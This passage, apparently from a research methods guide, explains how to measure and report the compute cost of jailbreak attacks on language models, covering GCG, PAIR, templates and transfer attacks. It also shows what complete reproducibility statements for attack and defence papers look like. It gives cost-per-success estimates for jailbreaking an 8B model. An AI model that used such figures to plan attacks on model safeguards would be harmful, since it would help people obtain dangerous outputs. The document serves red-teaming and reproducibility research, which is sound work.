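Memory determines whether a team can run the experiment at all. For a 3-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues measured peak memory use of 56 GB for the standard version of the training and 15 GB for their own. Both versions fit on a single GPU if it is an H200, but a gaming card with 24 GB could run only their version.

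The phrase "one GPU" also leaves out computing done on other people's hardware. Suppose an attack sends a commercial chatbot 60 queries for each of 200 requests, and each reply is 500 tokens long. The replies total 6 million tokens, which cost $60 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The researchers may need only a laptop, while the chatbot's owner does most of the computing and charges them for it.

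### How often do papers give even the basics?

Surveys suggest that many papers don't give enough information to work out a cost. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* covers about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. Only 24.2% reported the type of GPU, 16.5% the number of GPUs, and 12.9% how long the model took to run.

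These rates are probably too low, because the team used a language model to read the papers and it missed some of the reported details. In 312 papers whose authors answered a survey, human readers found the number of GPUs in 172, while the language model found it in 116. If it missed the same share elsewhere, the true rate would be about 25% instead of 16.5%.

The survey also suggests that published figures are often incomplete. In 140 cases, the team could compare the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the author's account. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 65 of these cases (46%) and fewer in 21 (15%). Some authors explained that the extra GPUs had run experiments they left out of the paper, or that the paper described only the set-up behind most of their results.

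Reporting has improved in language technology. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that the share of papers naming a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share giving both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. The study's software agreed fairly well with human readers, so these rates are more reliable than the earlier ones.

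But even the 49% may not say how long the GPUs ran, and neither study reports separate rates for attack papers.

### Six ways to count

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Time from start to finish | Falls if the team uses more or faster GPUs |
| GPU-hours | Number of GPUs × hours in use | Depends on the GPU model and the quality of the code |
| Queries | Requests sent to the model | One query can involve very different amounts of work |
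| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Ignores the size of the model |
| Money | Rent, electricity and paid access | Prices change, and borrowed hardware looks free |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic that the models perform | Requires the model's size, and ignores memory and idle time |

The best measure depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone planning a rerun needs to know the GPU-hours and memory used. For a hosted model, the number of queries indicates whether the provider might notice the attack, and the number of tokens determines most of the bill. FLOPs are best for comparing attacks run on different hardware, but outsiders usually can't calculate them for a commercial model because its owner keeps the model's size secret.

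Query counts are the easiest to misread because papers define a query differently. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox counts every forward pass, or run of the network. Ehghaghi and colleagues allow each attack ten queries per request, but for GCG, the automated search described earlier, each query involves testing 128 candidate texts. Ten GCG queries under their definition can therefore be about 1,280 under the toolbox's.

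### How to estimate FLOPs

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, its parameters. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter per token, so a forward pass costs about

FLOPs = 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens.

The compute table in Beyer, Scholten and colleagues' *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) can serve as a check. They count 7.5 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, excluding those that only turn tokens into numbers. A 256-token answer should therefore take 2 × 7.5 billion × 256 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹² FLOPs, or 3.8 TFLOPs, which matches their table.

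White-box attacks also need backward passes, which calculate how a small change would affect the output. A full backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, or 4NL, because it calculates the effects of changing both the parameters and the values passing between layers. An attack that alters only the prompt doesn't need the calculation for the parameters, so He and colleagues count 2NL for such attacks. Beyer and colleagues count the full 4NL, and Ehghaghi and colleagues count 6NL, which includes an allowance for GCG's extra work.

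This disagreement hardly affects the total for GCG, because most of its compute goes to forward passes on its many candidates. With 128 candidates, the three rules give totals within 2% of each other. But for an attack that uses one forward and one backward pass at each step, they give 4NL, 6NL and 8NL. One paper could then report twice as much compute as another for identical work, so authors need to state which rule they used.

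Researchers also need to state which tokens they counted. Beyer and colleagues report 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B, with 512 candidates. That is equivalent to only about 43 tokens per candidate, because efficient code processes the unchanged start of the prompt once and reuses the stored computation. Code that reprocessed the whole prompt for every candidate would need about five times as much computation for the same result.

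The formula is an approximation that omits part of the attention computation, which becomes significant for very long prompts. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N should count only those. For an image generator, authors can measure the FLOPs for one run of the network and multiply by the number of runs per image. The number of runs is often twice the number of steps, because guidance requires a second run at each step.

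FLOPs don't always predict running time. He et al. estimated that their method used 31.5% fewer FLOPs than standard training on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and measured a time saving of 31.8%. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the time saving was only 12.7%, less than the FLOP estimate. They attribute this to fixed overheads such as starting each calculation and moving data around in memory. A paper that claims to make an attack or defence more efficient should therefore report both FLOPs and running time.

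### A worked example

Suppose a team runs GCG for 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B, using Beyer and colleagues' figure for each step. The search for one target, meaning one harmful request, costs

250 × 3.3 × 10¹⁴ = 8.25 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision that researchers typically use for these models. Real programs don't reach this, so assume 40%, or about 125 trillion. Then

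8.25 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 660 seconds

or 11 minutes per target. A hundred targets take 18.4 GPU-hours. If the attack succeeds on 40 of them, each success costs 0.46 GPU-hours. This includes the time spent on the 60 failures, since the attacker can't know beforehand which targets will fail. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the whole experiment costs $37, or about 92 cents per success.

The weakest part of this estimate is the 40%. The results for other values are:

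| Share of peak speed | Time per target | 100 targets | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 minutes | 18.4 GPU-hours | 0.46 GPU-hours |
| 20% | 22 minutes | 36.7 GPU-hours | 0.92 GPU-hours |
| 4% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 184 GPU-hours | 4.6 GPU-hours |

Measurements suggest the whole range is possible. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran GCG on the same model for 100 targets and needed 24 A100-hours. They allowed up to 500 steps but stopped early when a search had succeeded or stalled. The runs therefore aren't directly comparable, but the estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

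Ehghaghi and colleagues' code seems to have run at well below 40% of the peak speed of their L40S GPU. At 40%, their formula implies that ten GCG steps on each of 200 requests should take about an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model. They report 3 to 10 hours depending on the model's size, so the largest models probably took close to ten, which implies that the GPU ran at less than 5% of its peak. A team that calculated GPU-hours from FLOPs without timing a run could be wrong by a factor of ten.

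### Finding an attack and using it

The 18.4 GPU-hours cover only the search. Running the altered prompt through the model to get an answer takes very little additional compute by comparison. One GCG step uses as many FLOPs as generating about 87 answers of 256 tokens, so the full search for one target uses as many as generating about 21,700 such answers.

Asking for more answers therefore takes little extra compute. After 250 steps of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues found an attack success rate (ASR) of 37% with one answer per request and 79% with 50. The extra answers add about 0.2% to the FLOPs. With the search compute from the example, the GPU-hours per success fall from 0.50 to 0.23.

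Repeating the requests without any attack took even less computation. Beyer and colleagues sent each unaltered request to the same model 50 times and got at least one harmful answer for 46% of the requests. Generating those 50 answers takes fewer FLOPs than one GCG step. An attack paper should therefore compare its attack with repetition that uses the same amount of computation, not just the same number of tries.

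However, writing answers takes longer than an estimate based on FLOPs, because the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory for each token, about 16 GB for this model. An A100 with 80 GB of memory can read about 2,000 GB a second, so an answer of 256 tokens takes at least two seconds, although the arithmetic alone would take 0.03 seconds at 40% of peak speed. Writing many answers at once avoids most of this delay, because the GPU can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. Beyer and colleagues note that the savings in time depend on writing answers together in this way.

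A cost per success also depends on the judge. When people checked a sample of answers that Beyer and colleagues' judge had marked as harmful, they agreed with 59% of those from runs with a single answer. They agreed with 54% in borderline cases, where the judge had accepted only one of many answers. If 59% of the 40 successes in the example are real, the cost per real success rises from 0.46 GPU-hours to 0.78. (The corrected success rates in the same appendix imply that nearer 79% are real, which would give 0.58. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

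*AdversariaLLM* records the compute used to find an attack separately from the compute used to sample outputs. The FLOP figure it logs for each step excludes sampling, but anyone can calculate the sampling compute afterwards from the saved answers. Of the four other evaluation tools in the paper's comparison, only one tracks resource use at all, and it records just the total time for a whole run.

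Some attacks have a large one-time cost and a small cost per target. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis spent 24 A100-hours on separate GCG searches for 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.24 hours each. They also ran a search for a single text to use with any request, which took 4 hours. If both methods worked equally well, the single text would be cheaper for anyone with more than about 17 targets. In general,

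cost per success = (one-time cost + targets × cost per target) ÷ successes

The final figure from this formula applies only to the number of targets used in the paper. If the paper also reports the one-time cost and the cost per target, readers can recalculate the figure for their own number of targets.

### *Risk Under Pressure*

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that the attack success rate (ASR) at a fixed number of queries doesn't show how much effort an attack took, because a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth both count as broken. They instead propose a risk-compute curve, which plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average FLOPs spent per request so far. The curve shows how much computation the attack needs to reach a 50% success rate.

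The table compares GCG, PAIR (in which a second language model rewrites the prompt) and a set of ready-made templates on 200 requests from HarmBench. It shows the average TFLOPs per request that each attack needed to reach a 50% attack success rate (ASR), followed by its ASR after ten queries.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before chat training | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
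| Tulu 3 8B, after first stage of chat training | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

The templates needed the least computation to reach 50% on every model. On the final version of Tulu 3, they used about a twentieth of GCG's computation and succeeded more often. Later stages of training also made Tulu 3 easier to attack than it was after the first stage. Extra safety training somewhat increased the computation needed to attack Qwen3 4B with PAIR or templates, but made the model much easier to attack with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training used ordinary language, which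 is very different from the text GCG produces.

An average cost can hide large differences between kinds of request. For Qwen3 4B with the extra safety training, the cost of reaching 50% with templates was about five times higher for harassment than for cybercrime.

"Not reached" doesn't mean that a model can withstand GCG, because a longer search might well have crossed 50%. Ten steps with 128 candidates make 1,280 forward passes per request, which is 0.5% of the 256,000 that GCG's default settings allow. The curves are useful for showing what an attacker can achieve with little compute, but they stop long before most published GCG experiments do.

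The totals also don't match the paper's own formula. The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters, and the paper gives its average input as about 2,000 tokens. One judgement should therefore cost

2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 TFLOPs

But several totals in the table are well below this, including 9 TFLOPs for templates on the first version of Tulu 3 and 8 TFLOPs on the smallest Qwen model.

Leaving out the judge doesn't explain the difference. Ten answers from the smallest Qwen model take about 3 TFLOPs at most, so the 8 must include something else. A likelier explanation is that the stated lengths are in characters, roughly four to a token. One judgement would then take about 8 TFLOPs, a single template attempt on the first version of Tulu 3 about 9, and a single GCG step on that model about 61, close to the 59 in the table. This fits all three figures well, but only the code or the authors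 could confirm it.

If that is right, comparisons between the attacks still hold, but judging makes up most of the templates' cost. An attacker who reads the answers wouldn't need a judge. Without the cost of judging, GCG would cost several tens of times as much as the templates on the first version of Tulu 3, instead of about six times.

Including the judge also changes how steeply the total cost rises with model size. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the cost rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. GCG's cost rises mostly because each pass through a larger model takes more arithmetic. The templates' total rose less because it includes the judge, which stays the same size. Authors should therefore report the judge's cost separately from the attack's.

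Ehghaghi and colleagues also report average efficiency, in risk per TFLOP. Their formula actually gives a plain average of the risk, not a risk per TFLOP, so the computation needed to reach 50% is the safer figure to quote.

### Two cost appendices

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis took their GPU hours from their cluster's job scheduler records and checked them against timers in their code. These records are more reliable than memory, and most university clusters keep them.

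Some jobs used half of an A100, so the researchers divided those hours by two. Others ran on the faster H100. The researchers timed the same step on both processors and found that one H100-hour equalled between 1.5 and 1.8 A100-hours, depending on the model. The appendix lists the compute used to search for each attack on each model, so a reader can look up the figure for a single experiment. One group of attacks is listed at zero because it needs no search, but the appendix separately gives the time taken to produce and judge those answers, about 7 hours.

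The figures add up to about 450 hours, but 102 of those, nearly a quarter, come from an experiment the authors hadn't planned. They had run one search with the wrong setting, noticed the mistake, and kept the results as an extra comparison. If they had discarded the results, the appendix would have left out those hours, because it excludes failed, cancelled and discarded runs as well as development and testing. The authors state this exclusion clearly, so readers know that the project used more than 450 hours.

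He et al. instead estimated the compute for their whole project, at "approximately 800 GPU-hours". This is a better guide to what a similar project would need, but it is a rough figure for a mixture of processors, with no breakdown by experiment. They partly make up for this by giving a FLOP formula for each method, and times and memory use measured on a named GPU.

Each appendix has what the other lacks. A good report would combine a breakdown by experiment with a total for the whole project, as the optional parts of the CVPR form do. For the worked example, with invented figures for everything except the search, it could be as short as this:

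> The search took 18.4 GPU-hours on one A100 (80 GB) for 100 targets, at 250 steps and 8.25 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per target. It succeeded on 40 targets. Generating and judging answers took another 0.5 GPU-hours. Failed and preliminary runs took about 60 GPU-hours. We made no paid queries.

### Does a cheap attack mean a dangerous one?

A cost of 92 cents per success is less alarming than it sounds because it applies to a model with only 8 billion parameters. Models of this size are popular in attack research because they fit on one GPU. Neither Beyer and colleagues nor Ehghaghi and colleagues tested any above 10 billion. Small models are usually less capable, so their harmful answers are less likely to give an attacker real help.

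On a model with 50 times as many parameters, the same search would take far more compute, about 920 GPU-hours for 100 targets. The model also wouldn't fit on one GPU, since its parameters alone would fill about ten 80 GB A100s. It might also be harder to attack, which would further increase the GPU-hours per success.

Attackers can sometimes avoid this computation by searching on a small model and using the result on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with GCG and Qwen3 8B, and the attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose over the first few queries and then levelled off, so more of the same computation probably wouldn't have helped much.

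An attack with a low success rate can still use little compute per success. Suppose the team in the worked example searches on a model one-fifteenth the size, and 15 of the 100 results work on the larger one. The search takes about 1.2 GPU-hours, or 0.08 per success, compared with 0.46 per success for attacking the larger model directly. This suits an attacker who needs any 15 harmful answers, but not one who needs a particular answer that isn't among them. Authors therefore need to report the ASR alongside the GPU-hours per success.

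Researchers also need to name the model they ran the search on. Ehghaghi and colleagues name the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters in their results, but a Tulu model with 8 billion in their description of the experiment. Each step of the search would take about 16 times as much compute on the Tulu model, so the compute saved by transfer depends on which model they used.

The cost of running an attack also excludes the cost of developing it. In the survey of foundation-model researchers, a typical project took about four months and had between four and five contributors on average. Their salaries would far exceed the $900 that 450 A100-hours cost at $2 an hour. Other researchers don't have to pay for that work once the authors publish working code.

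The computation an attack needs may also fall over time. Beyer and colleagues matched some existing attacks with up to 100 times less computation, mainly by stopping the search early and sampling more answers from the model. A published figure is therefore an upper limit on the computation needed for the same success rate.

Whether a cost deters an attacker depends on what the answer is worth to them. Paying 92 cents for each spam email would make little sense, since other tools can write them for almost nothing. But even a price a thousand times higher would hardly deter someone who wanted real help with a weapon.

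## What does a complete reproducibility statement look like?

A complete reproducibility statement gives enough detail to trace the paper's main number back to an exact model, a set of requests, a judge and a count of tries. It also lists what the authors withhold and which results nobody can check without it. This takes less than a page. The two examples below are invented, including their models, identifiers and results.

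### An attack on a text model

The weak version would fit almost any attack paper:

> We release our code and data. We ran all experiments on one GPU, and the appendix lists our hyperparameters. We withhold some data for safety reasons but will share it on reasonable request.

The full version could only belong to one:

> Over three complete runs, with seeds 11, 12 and 13, the attack succeeded on 128, 123 and 133 of 200 requests, an average of 64%. A request counts as a success if the judge accepts at least one of five answers. Without the attack, 18 requests (9%) succeeded, also with five answers each. The target is Larch 8B Chat, commit 4e1c9a7, with 16-bit weights, the default chat template and no system prompt. We sampled answers at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 512 tokens. The judge is Alder 14B, commit b83d02f, at temperature 0, with the instructions in judge.txt. On 150 answers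 that we labelled ourselves, it wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected eleven. We took 80 of the requests from JailbreakBench and wrote the other 120. We developed the attack on 40 different requests. Archive record EX-4417, version 2, contains the code, settings, all 240 requests and the judge's verdict on every answer. We withhold the 600 altered prompts and the text of all 4,000 answers, because some answers give usable instructions for causing harm and the prompts may work on other models. Our university's data office gives access to researchers who prove their identity, describe their project and agree not to share the files. The office replies within 14 days. Without access, readers cannot check whether the judge's verdicts on our answers are right. Each run took 37 GPU-hours on one A100 (80 GB) and used up to 41 GB of memory. Failed and preliminary runs took another 140 GPU-hours.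 The test script runs ten steps of the attack on each of four harmless requests. It takes about four minutes on an A100 and should print "4 requests, 20 answers, 0 errors, final loss 1.83". The loss may differ by up to 0.05.

| Line | Claim that a reader can check |
|---|---|
| 1 | The attack succeeds on 64% of requests, far more than five tries without it |
| 2 | This rate applies to one particular version of Larch 8B Chat |
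| 3 | The judge can recognise a harmful answer |
| 4 | The attack works on requests that the team didn't use to develop it |
| 5 | The 64% follows from the judge's verdicts, which anyone can add up without a GPU |
| 6 | None, but readers learn that they have to trust the verdicts unless they get access |
| 7 | The attack runs on one GPU, in 37 hours |
| 8 | None, but a failed test reveals a faulty installation before anyone spends 37 hours |

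The three separate results in line 1 also show a second team roughly how close its own result should be. A team with 125 successes would clearly have reproduced the result, but 90 would be too few.

The restriction in line 6 mainly protects the answers, because anyone with the public code can search for new prompts in 37 GPU-hours, which would cost about $74 at $2 an hour. If the team thought the prompts themselves were too dangerous to release, it would also have to restrict the search code and tell readers that they can't rerun the attack without access.

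### A defence for an image generator

Weak version:

> Our defence reduces the attack success rate on a popular image generator from 58% to 5% without affecting ordinary use. We used standard settings throughout. We will release our code upon acceptance.

Full version:

> 1. We generated four pictures for each of 400 attack prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any picture was unsafe. The defence reduced the number of successful prompts from 232 (58%) to 20 (5%). It also refused 21 of 1,000 harmless prompts (2.1%).
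> 2. Our strongest adaptive attack used the filter's weights and threshold, and could reword each prompt up to 50 times. It succeeded on 352 prompts (88%) without the defence and 124 (31%) with it. Two other adaptive attacks reached 12% and 19% with the defence.
> 3. The generator is Heron 2, commit 7d90be1, with 16-bit weights, the Euler scheduler, 28 steps, a guidance strength of 4.5 and seeds 0 to 3. We turned off its built-in safety filter.
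> 4. The defence is version 1.0 of our prompt filter, commit c15fa38. It refuses prompts that score above 0.62. We used this threshold for every result.
> 5. The judge is PictureCheck 3.1, with a threshold of 0.5. Three volunteers labelled 300 pictures, and the judge missed 14 of the 120 that they considered unsafe. We confirmed every reported success by eye.
> 6. Archive record EX-5093, version 1, contains the filter's weights, the code for the defence and all three adaptive attacks, every test prompt, and the judge's score for every picture. We do not share the pictures with anyone, because some show graphic violence, but readers can generate them again from the prompts and seeds.
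> 7. We cannot share the filter's 12,000 training prompts, because they came from a company's customers and our contract forbids it. Nobody else can get them. Readers can test the trained filter, but cannot check our claim that 12,000 prompts are enough to train one.
> 8. We used one L40S (48 GB) and up to 31 GB of memory. Training took 9 GPU-hours, the fixed prompts 5 and the adaptive attacks 210. Six abandoned versions of the filter took another 85.
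> 9. The test script runs the filter on 20 prompts and generates one harmless picture. It takes about three minutes and should print "9 of 20 refused, picture matches".

With line 1, readers can check both the headline claim and the claim about ordinary use. The filter refuses one harmless prompt in 48, which the weak version described as "without affecting ordinary use".

Line 2 covers the claim that the defence holds up against someone who has studied it. The defence does so only partly, and an abstract that mentioned the 5% without the 31% would be misleading. Because the archive includes the weights and the attack code, readers can also try to beat 31%.

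Lines 3 and 4 let readers confirm that the low attack success rate and the low refusal rate came from the same generator and threshold. Line 5 concerns the claim that the remaining pictures are safe. The judge missed about 12% of the unsafe pictures in the labelled sample, so the true success rates are probably somewhat higher than reported.

Line 6 lets readers recalculate every percentage from the scores, or generate the pictures again and judge them differently. Line 7 marks the one claim that nobody outside the team can check. Line 8 lets readers check whether the defence is as easy to train as the paper claims, and shows that attacking it took far more computation than building it. The test in line 9 checks only that the filter and generator work on the reader's machine.

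### How to word a withheld item

For each withheld item, both full versions state what it is, why the authors withhold it, who can get it, and which result readers can't check without it. Real papers usually state the first two.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a paper on an automated attack, is a typical case. It releases the search code, settings and judges, but withholds the full set of successful templates because they work against large, recent models. The open-science section contains no offer to share the templates with anyone, and no note that readers can't examine the original successes without them.

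*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, has a much better access rule. Researchers who want the full samples must give an affiliation and a verifiable email address, describe their project, promise not to pass the files on, and acknowledge how far the problems have been fixed. The paper could also have stated which of its findings depend on those samples.

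Papers that withhold some materials can easily overstate what the public ones allow readers to check. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) withholds its altered models and raw counselling data, for good reasons, and provides cleaned examples and offline scripts that it calls "sufficient to audit the reported claims". These may be enough to check the calculations, but readers cannot retrain the models on the same data. A more accurate statement would be "Readers can recalculate our success rates, but cannot repeat the training."

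*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends keeping attack prompts, code and detailed settings private, but storing them securely with timestamps, outputs and scores for authorised auditors. If a paper does this, its reproducibility statement should also name the auditors and list the results they confirmed.

### The minimum, and what helps beyond it

Without these items, a second team can't properly check the main number:

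- the numbers of successes and trials, the rule for a success, and the tries allowed per request
- the exact model, with its precision, prompt set-up and generation settings
- the test requests
- the code for the attack or defence, with the settings that produced the main number
- the judge's exact version, instructions or threshold
- the verdict on every try, and the outputs too if the model is hosted
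- for a defence, the results of an adaptive attack, the same attacks' results without the defence, and the share of harmless requests refused
- a permanent link to the exact version of the files
- each withheld item and the result that depends on it

If authors restrict access to any of the files, only the people who get access can do the full check.

The other details in the two full statements, such as repeat runs, hand-checked labels, memory, GPU-hours and failed runs, help others judge and reuse the work. The minimum should include compute if the paper makes a claim about it, such as that the attack needs only one GPU.

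The paper should contain everything that changes how a reader interprets the main number, because many readers will never open the archive and the archive could disappear. In the invented examples, the whole statement belongs in the paper. The archive should hold long lists and anything a computer has to read, such as exact software versions, requests, verdicts, logs and the test script.

The archive's front page should repeat the hardware, running time and expected output. The record for *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of jailbreaks and defences, has a checksum and a link to the code, but its description gives none of these details, so people may have to download 481.5 MB to find out whether they can run it.

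Archives such as Zenodo also provide an identifier that covers all versions of a record. USENIX Security recommends it for artifacts that may still change during evaluation, in which case the paper should give the version number too. The conference requires authors to flag code that performs malicious or destructive operations, so reviewers can take precautions before running it.

### How do real statements compare?

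*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR paper on an automated jailbreak, has a three-sentence reproducibility statement that points to the sections describing the method and settings and links to code on GitHub "to ensure full reproducibility". The rest of the paper contains much more, including the judge's complete instructions and the list of phrases that count as refusals. Multiplying the reported time per step by the average number of steps gives roughly 31 to 36 minutes per request for attacking Llama 2, if the timings apply to that model.

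The paper doesn't identify the snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo that acted as judge. People then reviewed the answers that the judge had accepted, "to avoid possible false negatives". This can catch false positives, but not harmful answers that the judge rejected. Since people made the final decision, a second team would also need their labels.

Two papers from USENIX Security 2025 have separate artifact appendices that are closer to the full versions above. *TwinBreak* (Krauß, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2025) describes an attack that removes the safeguards from open-weight models, and *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against jailbreaks. Both appendices link each of three main claims to an experiment and a table in the paper.

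| | Xu and colleagues | Krauß and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the details are | Statement and paper | Artifact appendix | Artifact appendix |
| Permanent archive | No, GitHub only | Yes | Yes |
| Commit of the target models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hardware | One A800 (80 GB) | One L40S (48 GB) | At least two 24 GB GPUs |
| Time | 6 to 7 seconds per step | About 13 hours for all three experiments | About 7 hours for all three experiments |
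| Acceptable difference | Not stated | 1–5% | "Some variations" |
| Failed runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the three documents meets the minimum, because none gives the exact version of the models under attack. Some of the missing details may be in the repositories.

The TwinBreak appendix lists exact package versions, warns that newer versions of one package may fail, and gives the commit of the judging code. But its tolerance of "1–5%" could be relative or in percentage points. If the published rate were 20%, a 5% tolerance would allow 19% to 21% if it is relative, or 15% to 25% if it is in percentage points. The three prepared experiments also stop at models with 13 billion parameters, while the paper goes up to 70 billion, so completing them doesn't check the results for the largest models.

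The appendix also shows why a reproducibility statement should name the GPU. The attack took 162 seconds in the paper and 16 seconds when its authors ran it on different hardware.

The TwinBreak and JBShield appendices each include a short test. The TwinBreak test prints a sentence confirming that the system is ready. The JBShield test is more useful because it prints the number of prompts loaded for each of nine attacks, such as 850 for one and 50 for another, so a missing or incomplete file would be obvious immediately.

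For attacks that search for prompts against a particular model, JBShield also reruns the search on the defended model instead of reusing old prompts, as every defence paper should. Its archive includes the resulting prompts, so readers can check the reported fall in the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Some reproducibility statements are precise about one item and vague about the next. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports several seeds, a spread of two to three percentage points between them, and a script for every table. But it gives the version of PyTorch, its main software library, only as "latest stable at time of submission", and promises to make the code public after acceptance.

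### Do these statements become boilerplate?

*The Trojan Example* (2025), a jailbreak paper, promises to move its files to a "permanent, immutable data repository (e.g., GitHub)", although GitHub is neither permanent nor immutable. The statement apparently borrows the wording of an open-science policy without meeting its requirements.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Someone who invented their results could fill one in as easily as anyone else. That is true, but a false statement is easier to catch when it is specific. A reader can check a statement that names commit 4e1c9a7 by downloading and running the code, but can't disprove "we ensured reproducibility".

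Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of whether checklists change what authors report, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, but the rise began well before the first checklist. For each conference, they measured how quickly seven kinds of reporting were improving before and after it introduced a checklist or, at ICLR, an optional statement. Reporting improved faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, which is what one might expect if the checklists had no effect.

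This test could easily miss a real benefit, because reporting can't keep rising at the same speed once most authors do it, and 91% of papers used open datasets by 2024. ICML also had only two years of data after its checklist. At NeurIPS, which had the first checklist, five of the seven trends were faster afterwards, compared with 10 of 28 at the other four conferences, although five out of seven could be luck.

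The clearest exception is hardware, where reporting improved faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing their hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 a year after it. Other factors, such as growing interest in computing costs, may have contributed. But authors know what hardware they used and often forget to mention it, so a direct question should help most there.

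Some evidence, however, suggests that checklists help. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites the high share of NeurIPS submissions that included materials when a checklist called for them. NeurIPS also began to expect code that year, so the checklist may not be the only cause. The paper also points out that most research on checklists measures what authors report, not whether anyone can reproduce their results.

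Checklists seem more useful when somebody acts on the answers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a checklist with a row for every experimental table and figure. In each row, authors give the command to run, the expected output and running time, the acceptable difference in results, and whether others can reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then runs what it can, and people review any problem it reports before the report goes to the authors.

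At the STAI-X 2026 conference, the agent checked 133 results from 36 accepted papers. Only 48 of the checks succeeded, but the agent judged that 68 of the 85 failures needed no action from the authors, who in some cases had already declared the limitation. After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. They eventually closed all 20, though in some cases nobody had confirmed the full result. Authors had a strong reason to respond because the conference would not publish a paper with an open issue.

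There was no comparison group without a checklist, so these figures don't show how much the checklist contributed. Dong and colleagues found that authors' answers influenced what the agent checked and whether it reported problems, so authors could use the checklist to steer it away from weak results. They also cite an earlier test of an AI assistant that assessed NeurIPS checklists without running code. Rewriting the checklist explanations improved the assessments even though the papers hadn't changed.

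A full statement should take an hour or two to write if the authors' program has saved the commit, settings, seed, verdicts and running time of every run from the start, including the failed ones. Reconstructing all this on the night of the deadline will take much longer, and the authors will probably have to guess at the failed runs.
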